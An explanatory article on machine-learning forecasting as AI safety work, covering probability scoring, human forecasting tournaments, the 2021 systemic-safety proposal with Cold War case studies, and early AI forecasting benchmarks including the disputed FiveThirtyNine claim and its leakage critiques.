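# Machine learning forecasting and decision support as AI safety work, from the 2021 proposal to AI-for-epistemics funding

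## Probability forecasts and how they are scored

Machine learning forecasting and decision support is a strand of AI safety work that aims to build AI systems that estimate how likely future events are and help people decide what to do about them. Supporters reason that governments, companies and laboratories with better foresight would make fewer catastrophic mistakes in handling powerful technology, including AI. A research agenda for machine learning safety proposed the idea in 2021. Since then, researchers have built AI forecasters, run contests between them and skilled humans, and tested whether people forecast better with an AI adviser. Funders have supported some of this work as "AI for epistemics", the use of AI to help people and institutions form accurate beliefs and reason well. Most of the evidence consists of probabilities stated before an event and scored after it.

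### What makes a question forecastable

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US joint chiefs of staff to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs thought it had roughly a 30% chance of success, and told Kennedy it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly understood something more hopeful (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

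Vague words also make it hard to show that a forecaster was wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean 10% or 90% depending on the context. A forecaster whose prediction fails can also always reply that the event nearly happened or that it will still happen. A forecastable question prevents this by describing an event so precisely that strangers would agree on whether it occurred. It also has a date and, ideally, a named source that will settle the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes the date and the criterion for deciding whether the event occurred in its definition of an event question. A typical question, from a tournament described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), asked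 whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Forecasters say that a question has "resolved" when its answer is known.

A judgmental forecast is a probability for an event that data and a statistical model alone cannot settle. Statistical models, such as those used for weather and the economy, work well where there are large tables of past measurements. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a property company that wants to know whether a building will gain value next year. A model can use the prices of similar buildings. Then a news article reports that a nearby building's foundation is shifting and that the building has begun to tilt. This news clearly pushes the price down, but it is hard to put into the model. The *Request for Proposals* from the philanthropic funder Coefficient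 Giving gives more serious cases: new and untested technology, and extreme events that have never occurred, such as nuclear war. The two methods overlap, since good judgmental forecasters usually start from whatever statistics they can find.

### The Brier score

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier proposed what is now the usual score for probability forecasts, while working on rain at the US Weather Bureau. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The Brier score is the average over all the questions. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 meaning complete confidence in the wrong answer every time. Someone who says 50%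 to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

(Brier's own version added the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out exactly twice as large on a yes-or-no question. Psychologists often still use it. All figures here are on the 0-to-1 scale.)

Squaring the gap avoids a problem with a simpler rule, which gives forecasters the probability they put on whatever happened, with higher scores being better. That rule rewards exaggeration, as the *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, shows with a fair die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%. A forecaster who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80.

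Under the Brier score, exaggerating a forecast worsens the expected score. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The stated forecast does not affect the first term. The second is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction. So someone who believes 70% can expect 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying either 50% or 90%, and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if only the forecaster's true belief gives the best expected score.

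The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the forecaster is right and subtracts 2.3 if not. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score because one of the site's main goals is to forecast rare events with large consequences, for which the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a good deal but barely changes the Brier score.

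### Calibration, information and hard questions

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, the ones they call 20% likely about 20% of the time, and so on. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Brier's paper includes ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. Someone who had said 30% all ten times would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21, but their forecasts wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The forecasts Brier printed did better, scoring 0.095, because they distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones fairly well.

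The Brier score splits exactly into parts that show this:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events then happened. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated more likely events from less likely ones, and higher resolution lowers the score. Variability depends only on how often the event occurs, so it is the same for every forecaster, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The forecaster who always says 30% has no calibration error and no resolution, and so scores 0.21. A perfect forecaster also has no calibration error but has a resolution of 0.21, which brings the score to zero.

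Variability is also one reason why a raw Brier score means little on its own. If a set of questions covers events that happen 2% of the time, a forecaster who answers 2% to all of them scores about 0.02 without any skill. Nobody could expect that score on a series of close elections. The effect is large in real data too. Alur and colleagues report scores for superforecasters, people selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Their median forecasts scored 0.1110 on a set of 498 questions, and 0.0740 on the 76 of those questions that came from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The second score is a third lower because those questions were easier.

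Luck can outweigh skill on a single question. In September 2011 the tournament with the Berlusconi question also asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams trained in probability scored 0.72 on that question, worse than the score of about 0.66 for untrained people working alone, but this doesn't show that training hurts.

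Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations. Metaculus uses a peer score, which is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. If three people give 80%, 60% and 50% to an event that happens, their peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. The scores on any question add up to zero, so answering a hard question doesn't put a forecaster at a disadvantage. However, peer scores also depend on how good the other forecasters are, so a mediocre forecaster can score well against weak ones. Some benchmarks instead estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores for it.

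### Recalibration and averaging

If a forecaster's errors are regular, someone else can correct them afterwards, which is called recalibration. For example, if the events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen 80% of the time, replacing every 70% with 80% lowers the average score on those questions from 0.17 to 0.16, without any new knowledge of the events. A common method, Platt scaling, adjusts the whole range of probabilities with one formula. It converts each probability to log odds (the logarithm of the chance for divided by the chance against), multiplies by a constant, and converts back. With the constant that Alur and colleagues use, about 1.73, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%, 30% becomes 19%, and 50% stays at 50%.

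They pushed forecasts away from 50% because language models tend to hedge, saying perhaps 60% where 85% would be right. On the 498 questions, the adjustment improved their system's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. But it helps only when the forecasts are hedged. If events forecast at 70% do happen 70% of the time, the adjustment worsens the score from 0.21 to about 0.22. Something like this may explain a later result from the same laboratory. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to a forecaster that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on questions from mid-2026, and the Brier score got 1.7% worse.

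Averaging forecasts is safer than relying on one forecaster. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance and another a 90% chance to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while their mean forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. If the event does not happen, all the scores are far worse, but the mean forecast still beats the average of the two by the same 0.0225. With squared errors, the mean forecast beats the average individual score by exactly the variance of the individual forecasts, whatever the outcome. It may not beat the best forecaster, but nobody knows beforehand who that will be.

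The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one AI system, which give different answers each time. In Alur and colleagues' tests, a single run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. Yuan and colleagues cut their forecaster's score by 6.6% in the same way. At least for forecasts of quantities, few more elaborate ways of combining forecasts beat the simple average, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over fifty years of research.

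As a group grows more diverse, the average of its members' probabilities becomes underconfident, according to *Forecasting* (2020), another broad review. Suppose five people each hold a different piece of evidence for the same conclusion, and each says 70% based on their own piece. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen all five pieces would give a higher probability. People who average forecasts therefore often recalibrate the result.

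### From the Good Judgment Project to language models

Much of what researchers know about skilled human forecasters comes from tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock had published a study of about 29,000 predictions on world affairs by 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. But Tetlock had promised them anonymity and they had nothing to win, so the study measured how experts usually forecast rather than how well people can. IARPA ran its tournaments to find out how well people can forecast. Five university teams competed, and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year.

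It also ran experiments inside the contest, assigning volunteers at random to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to look for the rate of similar past events, to average whatever estimates they could find, and to watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone and others in online teams. After the first year the project took its 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, and put them in five teams of twelve. These were the superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues give second-year scores by the point in a question's life at which people made their forecasts (halved here to fit the 0-to-1 scale, which is approximate for the few questions with more than two outcomes):

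| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Working alone, training | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, training | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training and teamwork both improved forecasts, and because forecasters were randomly assigned to them, the improvement is hard to attribute to anything else. Tetlock and colleagues estimated gains of roughly 10% each from recruiting better forecasters, from training and from teamwork. The largest gain, a further 35% over plain averaging, came from the project's algorithm, which gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then pushed the result towards 0 or 1.

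The superforecasters' results are harder to interpret. They did not fall back towards the average in their second year, as would be expected if their first-year results had been luck, so skill was clearly involved. But the project selected them, gave them a flattering title and placed them among talented colleagues all at once, and no experiment separated these causes. They also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, argues in *Not So Fast* that discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work. If so, tests that have them forecast once and alone may not show how well they usually perform.

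In the newer tests, the forecaster is usually a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions. The text ends at a date called the training cutoff, and the model has no information about later events unless someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. OpenAI gives 31 May 2024 as the cutoff for its o3 model, so a question about the US election of November 2024 can test o3's forecasting. A question about an election in 2023 may only test its memory, which is one form of what researchers call leakage.

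## The 2021 proposal to make institutional decisions a machine learning safety problem

In September 2021, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues proposed treating AI forecasting as safety work in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The paper divides technical safety research into four problems. Three concern the AI systems themselves: making them withstand attacks and unusual events, monitoring them for misuse and unexpected behavior, and aligning their objectives with human values. The fourth, systemic safety, means using machine learning to improve the safety of the setting in which people build and use AI. An appendix compares monitoring to a warning sign on a wet floor, which helps people avoid the hazard, and systemic safety to a fan that dries the floor.

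The 2021 proposal gave two examples of systemic safety. One was using machine learning for cybersecurity, such as finding and repairing weaknesses in the software that AI systems run alongside. The other was using it to help political leaders and military commanders make better decisions, an approach the proposal called "speculative".

### The argument

The case for working on leaders' decisions takes up less than a page. It has four premises:

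1. A reliable technology is still dangerous if the institutions in charge of it make bad decisions. Nuclear weapons worked dependably during the Cold War, yet misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls.
2. Institutions make their most important decisions in crises, when events are uncertain and move quickly. Future crises may be just as risky, as countries continue to turn machine learning into weapons.
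3. Machine learning could give leaders better forecasts and point out things they have overlooked.
4. Leaders with this help would make fewer rash decisions and would be less likely to escalate a conflict by accident.

If all four are true, better forecasts and advice would make AI safer without changing anything about the AI systems that leaders control.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the fourth matters most and has the least support. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no example of a better forecast preventing an escalation, and wrote only that such tools "could help". They also gave no measurement of how good officials' judgment is.

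Some evidence on that came later from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials took surveys as part of their courses at four military colleges. Each estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on their militaries than the rest of the world combined. The statements they called 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Their Brier score on those statements was about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys were about as overconfident.

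These were quick answers to a survey, though, and careful written assessments can be underconfident instead, as an earlier study found for 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. Two minutes of training also made the officials noticeably less overconfident, so some of the improvement that machines were meant to provide in the 2021 proposal may be achievable with far less effort.

### A forecaster and an adviser

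One of the proposal's two tools, a forecaster, would give probabilities for events in the next few months or years, such as conflicts, epidemics and changes in industry. Human forecasters do this by piecing together scattered information. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a machine might read more of it, work faster, favor no political party and consider more perspectives.

They suggested testing the forecaster on pivotal historical events, while giving it only information from before each event. They also pointed out that a model trained only on older text could practice by estimating how likely the Soviet Union's collapse looked in 1980, which people today can't do because they know that it collapsed. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) built an early version of the proposed test in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*.

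However, a test made up only of pivotal events would be misleading. People call an event pivotal because it had large effects, so a program that predicted upheaval every time would get a perfect score. The test would also need crises that passed without large effects. And since pivotal events are rare, the result would depend heavily on luck.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the adviser to raise "crucial considerations", meaning questions or factors that leaders had missed and that would change their decision. It might find a risk that nobody had asked about and suggest ways to reduce it, whereas a forecaster can refine the estimate of a risk that someone has already described. The adviser could also supply similar past cases and base rates (how often such events have happened before). Later versions might identify who has a stake in the decision, propose measures of success, suggest options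 and set out the trade-offs between them.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed no test for the adviser, which is much harder to score than the forecaster because a list of considerations can't be compared with an outcome of 1 or 0. To find out whether a suggestion was crucial, researchers would have to know whether it changed leaders' decisions and whether the new decisions were better. This difficulty may be one reason most later research is about forecasters.

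Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that leaders might rely on the forecaster too much, and that a carelessly presented forecast might encourage them to take risks. For the first warning, they cited work on risk compensation, the tendency of people who feel protected to behave less carefully.

Better accuracy would make over-reliance less harmful, since leaders who accept forecasts without checking them would accept fewer wrong ones. But it could still lead them to take larger risks. If a forecaster correctly tells a president that an adversary has a 90% chance of backing down, the president may issue an ultimatum that a less certain president would have avoided, and in one such case out of ten the adversary will not back down.

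### The 2022 restatement

A year later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) listed the idea in an appendix as "ML for Improving Epistemics". This paper focused on existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The 2021 paper had emphasized these risks less, partly because of its audience. Hendrycks explained in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that many of the academics it was written for would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

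The new version explains more precisely how better decisions would reduce the danger from AI. Conflicts between great powers give countries a reason to develop devastating weapons, including AI weapons, and that reason would be weaker if leaders blundered into fewer conflicts. Hendrycks and Mazeika also hoped that the tools would protect leaders from highly persuasive AI systems and point out inconsistencies in their thinking. They expected that the tools could eventually become superhuman forecasters of geopolitical events.

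But Hendrycks and Mazeika called the whole area "tentative" and said it would be less fruitful if it had capabilities externalities that were hard to avoid. These are side effects of safety research that make AI systems more powerful in general. The same paper has a questionnaire that researchers can use to check their work for such side effects. Its questions include whether the work helps with general prediction, with reasoning, or with models accessing the internet. An AI system that researches a question online and estimates a probability needs all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not treat any one answer as decisive, but by their test forecasting looks more doubtful than most of the safety research they recommended.

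Both papers rated each research problem from one to three on importance, neglect and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). Decision-making got a two on all three in 2021, and its neglect rating rose to three in 2022. In the 2021 ratings, a two for importance meant that progress would directly reduce the risk of potential permanent catastrophes, while a three meant the same for "more plausible" catastrophes. So even the people who proposed this work did not put it at the top of their list. Hendrycks and Mazeika described their ratings as rough estimates.

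### What the tools could have added in Cuba

Hendrycks and Mazeika counted the Cuban Missile Crisis among the times the world came closest to a global catastrophe. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and the United States discovered them while the Soviets were still preparing the sites.

US intelligence agencies had considered this possibility and rejected it. In a formal estimate of 19 September 1962, they judged that the Soviets were sending weapons to Cuba mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They thought a Soviet submarine base was more likely than medium- or intermediate-range missiles, but that either would be incompatible with Soviet practice and policy. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, a later collection of essays, describes the estimate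 as one of the greatest blunders of its kind in the history of US intelligence.

Sherman Kent, who headed the board responsible for the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), which was secret at the time. He explained that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they looked at other dangerous moments of the Cold War, where the Soviets had nearly always been cautious. A forecaster that started from base rates would probably have made the same mistake, since the relevant base rate was close to zero.

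It could still have replaced the analysts' "highly unlikely" with a number. The CIA's director, John McCone, suspected that missiles were on the way, so an average of individual probabilities would have been somewhat higher than the agreed wording implied. A figure of 10%, say, might have led someone to ask what would happen if the analysts were wrong.

The strongest argument for the forecaster comes from the following weeks. In the six months before the photographs, US intelligence had collected more than a thousand reports from people in Cuba. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that seemed to relate to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made analysts stop and think, and all arrived after 19 September. A machine that read every report as it came in might have raised its probability of missiles in Cuba before the U-2 flight.

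That would have been difficult, because the few accurate reports were mixed with many false ones. Aerial photographs had repeatedly shown that observers on the ground were wrong. The Soviets also worked hard to deceive everyone, including their own soldiers. They named the operation after a town in Siberia and, as Heitchue (2022) describes, gave some units winter clothing. It is also unclear whether an earlier warning would have changed much. Kent thought the evidence justified only softer wording, and doubted that this would have led the government to act urgently. He had a reason to think so, because his board had made the mistake.

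The adviser looks more useful here. The analysts had already asked themselves whether the Soviets would put long-range missiles in Cuba, but they missed two narrower points that an adviser could have listed using only what they knew in September. The first was that the Soviets might see missiles as an even stronger way to deter an invasion, while still calling them defensive. Kent admitted that the analysts had not followed their own reasoning about deterrence that far. The second, which Kent raised with hindsight, was that the Soviets might have thought American resolve was weakening, because the United States had recently accepted setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos.

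The analysts might not have believed it. Kent wrote that they missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake", and a longer list of possibilities does not necessarily change a belief like that. Smith (2007) similarly wrote in *The Perils of Analysis*, an article for the CIA's journal, that being aware of mental traps "is not enough". Kent also warned that leaders who keep hearing the worst case either stop listening or become frightened into a bad decision. An adviser would therefore need to choose well which dangers to raise, and this takes much the same judgment that the analysts lacked.

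After the photographs confirmed that the missiles were there, President Kennedy had to choose a response, and his main options were an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. The forecaster would have had to make conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a Soviet nuclear response if the United States bombed the sites, with almost no similar cases to learn from. Kennedy could also choose only one course at a time, so nobody would have learned whether the forecasts for the others were right. The adviser could have helped by listing options, but Kennedy had a group of human advisers who spent days arguing about them.

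### The 1983 war scare

It is less certain that the Cold War's other famous close call, in November 1983, came close to nuclear war. That month NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which it practiced releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. In two estimates the following year, US intelligence agencies said firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict and that their public warnings of war were propaganda.

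In *The Soviet "War Scare"*, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990) concluded that this had been a serious error. It found that Soviet leaders had probably feared an American first strike, and that US intelligence had for years given this possibility too little weight. The board especially criticized the analysts for settling on one interpretation and explaining away the facts that did not fit.

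It called for analysts to write out each major interpretation in full and give it two weights: the probability that it was correct, and the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. The second weight can matter more than the first. Suppose an analyst in 1984 thought there was a 90% chance that the Soviets were bluffing and a 10% chance that they were truly afraid. If ignoring real fear would be a hundred times as harmful as ignoring a bluff, the expected harm of dismissing the fear (0.1 × 100 = 10) would be about eleven times that of dismissing the bluff (0.9 × 1 = 0.9). The analyst should then pay most attention to the less likely interpretation.

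This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues proposed three decades later. The forecaster would supply the probabilities, and the adviser the interpretations and the consequences of being wrong. The board's report is probably the best historical support for the proposal, because people who had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 officials identified the lack of this kind of analysis as the critical defect.

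However, some historians think there was no close call. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that the Soviet Union and its allies watched Able Archer calmly. If so, the analysts of 1984 were roughly right, as was a December 1983 CIA analysis that accused Moscow of "playing up" the danger of war. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that fought for twelve years to make the board's report public, takes the report as proof that the scare was real, but acknowledges "vehement disagreements". The episode is hard to use as a test for a forecaster because experts still disagree about the right answer decades later.

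The KGB had its own decision-support program, a computer model called VRYAN. It was supposed to compare Soviet and American strength and warn leaders if the Soviet Union fell so far behind that a preemptive attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board as saying that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on the model, which used more than 40,000 weighted elements. On this account, a program built to improve decisions in a crisis helped persuade leaders that they were in danger. Miles disagrees here too, and describes the intelligence effort behind the model as "nowhere near operational" in 1983. Even so, the plan illustrates the warning about risk-taking, because its designers wanted to know when to consider striking first, and a more accurate answer would not obviously have made anyone safer.

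### Were the close calls forecasting failures?

Hendrycks and colleagues blamed the Cold War's close calls on misunderstanding and political turbulence. The record gives mixed support to the idea that better forecasts could have solved these problems. In both episodes, analysts were too confident about what Soviet leaders were thinking and assumed that those leaders saw the world roughly as Americans did. A rough probability for each rival explanation would have helped, and so would a reminder that Soviet leaders might misjudge American intentions.

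But the analysts also lacked information. In 1962 the Soviets were hiding the missiles, and analysts reasoned their way to the wrong answer for months before U-2 photographs settled the question within days. In 1984, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the United States knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions. No forecaster could have fully made up for these gaps. The 2021 paper partly concedes this in an appendix table showing which hazards each line of research would help with. The table lists better decision-making as helping with unknowns and rare extreme events, but not with adversaries and deception.

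The danger in 1983, if there was one, also came from how the armed forces operated. NATO was practicing nuclear war at a tense moment, and its officers had received no guidance about what unusual Soviet behavior might mean. When they saw signs that parts of the Soviet armed forces were raising their alert level, they did nothing. The board thought this was the right decision but that they had made it on instinct. Better advice could have given them good reasons to stay calm. But a sudden rise in the forecast probability of a Soviet attack might have led them to raise their own alert level, which could have started an accidental escalation. The board recommended changes to how the United States managed its exercises, which would have reduced the danger whether or not forecasts improved.

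The Cold War supports the first premise of the 2021 argument much better than the fourth. It shows that dependable weapons can be very dangerous in a crisis, and that intelligence agencies can be confidently wrong about an adversary. It gives some reason to think an adviser would help, and less to think a forecaster would. It also suggests that having the tool may not be the hardest part. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board saw no simple organizational change that would give leaders a better sense of the risks they faced, and thought leaders would get that better sense only if they insisted on it.

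## Autocast and FiveThirtyNine: the first benchmark and a disputed superhuman claim

Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested testing an AI forecaster on past events while hiding what happened next. In 2022 Zou and colleagues, including Hendrycks, did this with Autocast, a collection of forecasting questions and old news articles. Two years later, a team at Hendrycks's organization announced that it had built a superhuman forecaster. Other researchers soon questioned the test behind the claim, many of them because of leakage, which is still the main problem with testing forecasters on past events.

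### Autocast

An earlier benchmark, ForecastQA, used questions written by people with no forecasting experience, and many of the questions made little sense. One asked how many people "the Representative of an internet" would speak to by September 2019. Zou and colleagues instead collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting sites: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. Some had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a Tesla would demonstrate fully autonomous driving before the end of 2021. Others asked for a number, a date or a choice from a list. Each question came with a crowd forecast, which combined the site users' forecasts and changed as users updated them.

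The researchers added more than 200 gigabytes of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by date, to recreate what people could have known at the time. A model could only read articles from before its question closed, and its training data could not cover the events it was tested on. The main model, Google's T5, had been trained on text written before 2020. The researchers trained it further on questions that had closed or resolved by May 2021, then tested it on later ones.

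One version of T5 answered without any news. Another read the ten most relevant articles for each question. A third system read one article a day and revised its forecast as it went, having learned from both the outcomes and the crowd's daily forecasts. The largest model of each kind scored as follows, with errors on numerical questions given as a percentage of the allowed range:

| Forecaster | Yes-or-no questions correct | Multiple-choice questions correct | Average error on numbers |
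|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 22.1% | 34.5% |
| T5, no news | 60.0% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| T5, ten articles | 65.4% | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| One article a day | 62.9% | 36.9% | 19.5% |
| Human crowd | 92.4% | 81.0% | 8.5% |

The models were far behind the crowd. The crowd's figures come from its last forecast before each question closed, when the answer was sometimes nearly clear, so its 92% accuracy doesn't measure how well people predict events months ahead. But the models could read the news up to the same point. Encouragingly, T5 improved steadily with size when it was given articles but not without them, which suggests that the larger versions were learning to use the evidence.

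An appendix gives the same argument as Hendrycks and Mazeika for how this work might reduce existential risk: leaders with better forecasts would blunder into fewer wars, which would ease the pressure to turn AI into weapons. The experiments tested only whether the forecasts were accurate. Zou and colleagues also listed several reasons why accurate forecasts might not help much:

- Noticing a danger that nobody had asked about, which was the job of the 2021 proposal's adviser, could be worth orders of magnitude more than refining a probability.
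- Nobody knows how to run a tournament that scores forecasts of very unlikely events, since it would take far too long for enough of them to happen.
- Leaders might put off a decision while they wait for a better forecast, or treat a 3% chance as no chance.

They were unsure whether the work would also make AI more capable in general. If researchers couldn't avoid this even by building better forecasting systems around existing models, they wrote, safety researchers should stop working on the problem. They hoped forecasting was a fairly separate skill, because among people intelligence predicts it only moderately well. Later evidence from AI weighs against this. In *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of its own tournaments and other research, Metaculus found that the biggest difference between forecasting bots was usually whether they ran on one of the most capable models available.

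### GPT-4 and the first search-based systems

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was far more capable than T5 but still a poor forecaster on its own. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered it in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and attracted 843 participants. Its forecasts on yes-or-no questions were significantly less accurate than the crowd's median forecast. Nobody knew the answers when GPT-4 made its forecasts, so leakage could not have affected the result.

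Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, came much closer to the crowd's accuracy. Their system searched for news, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. They tested it on questions from 2023 and 2024, because newer models had already learned about the events in Autocast. The system's average Brier score was 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149, but the system beat the crowd when it could choose which questions to answer and when.

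The forecasting company FutureSearch considered this paper the best of four such papers from 2024, but thought its title and abstract overstated the result. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch pointed out that Halawi and colleagues had themselves called a difference of 0.02 large when comparing models with a simple baseline. FutureSearch declared a conflict of interest, since simple systems that forecast at a superhuman level would make much of its work obsolete.

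It was harsher about a paper by Schoenegger and colleagues, which reported that the median forecast of twelve language models rivaled a human crowd. The paper counted two forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The crowd scored 0.19, so by this standard it would also have been rivaled by someone who answered 50% to every question, which gives a score of 0.25. The test also had only 31 questions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, cites an estimate that even with 50 questions, a moderately noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

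### FiveThirtyNine

On 8 September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Nate Silver, the election forecaster who founded the website FiveThirtyEight, had recently guessed that AI would need 15 or 20 years to become superhuman at forecasting. Phan, Zeng and colleagues wrote in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024) that their bot was already superhuman, and they put it online for anyone to try.

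The bot was a simple system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a long prompt that told the model to behave like an "AI that is superhuman at forecasting". The model first wrote search queries and received news and opinion articles. It summarized the key facts, listed reasons for and against the event, and weighed each reason. It then allowed for the tendency of news to be negative and sensational, and gave a tentative probability. Finally, it checked whether this number was sensible and adjusted it if necessary. It gave Donald Trump a 52% chance of winning the 2024 election.

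The team tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions about events that had already happened or failed to happen. They gave GPT-4o's training cutoff as October 2023 and told the search engine to return only articles published before a certain date. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points, and the crowd's was 87.0%. Accuracy usually means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, which gives a timid 51% the same credit as a confident 99%. The Brier scores in the team's technical report, as *AI forecasting in 2026* gives them, are more informative:

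| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine, before recalibration | 0.0999 |
| FiveThirtyNine, after recalibration | 0.0934 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |

So the bot was about 5% worse than the crowd before recalibration and 2% better after it.

Phan and colleagues argued that their bot was superhuman because it was about as good as a crowd, and a crowd forecasts better than almost any individual. They compared this to calling image classifiers superhuman even though they fail on some pictures that people find easy. FutureSearch proposed the stricter standard of consistently beating the crowd on many randomly chosen questions. One of its readers thought this was too much to ask, since the crowd is already superhuman. Both standards required the bot to at least match the crowd, and the critics doubted that it did.

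### The case against the claim

FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same recalibration. This is a fair question, because the bot trailed until its forecasts were recalibrated. But the crowd might not have gained much, since Zou and colleagues had found that crowd forecasts from these sites were already well calibrated. Either way, a lead of 0.0018 on 177 questions is too small to show that one forecaster is better than the other.

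The search engine caused a more serious problem because it could return news from after the cutoff date. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tried the team's own example in a comment on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the version of the announcement posted there. The team had asked the bot whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. Habryka searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" and excluded everything after 1 October 2023. The first result was an article dated August 2022, but the publisher had kept updating it and it now included news from 19 April 2024, so a bot that read it would have been reading about the events it was supposed to predict.

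Habryka later found that the team's code did check for a label showing when an article was last updated, but suspected that these labels were unreliable. One co-author replied that the team had screened for leaks more carefully than the critics assumed. The four-page technical report had not described this screening, so readers couldn't judge it. Nobody measured how many of the 177 forecasts had leaks.

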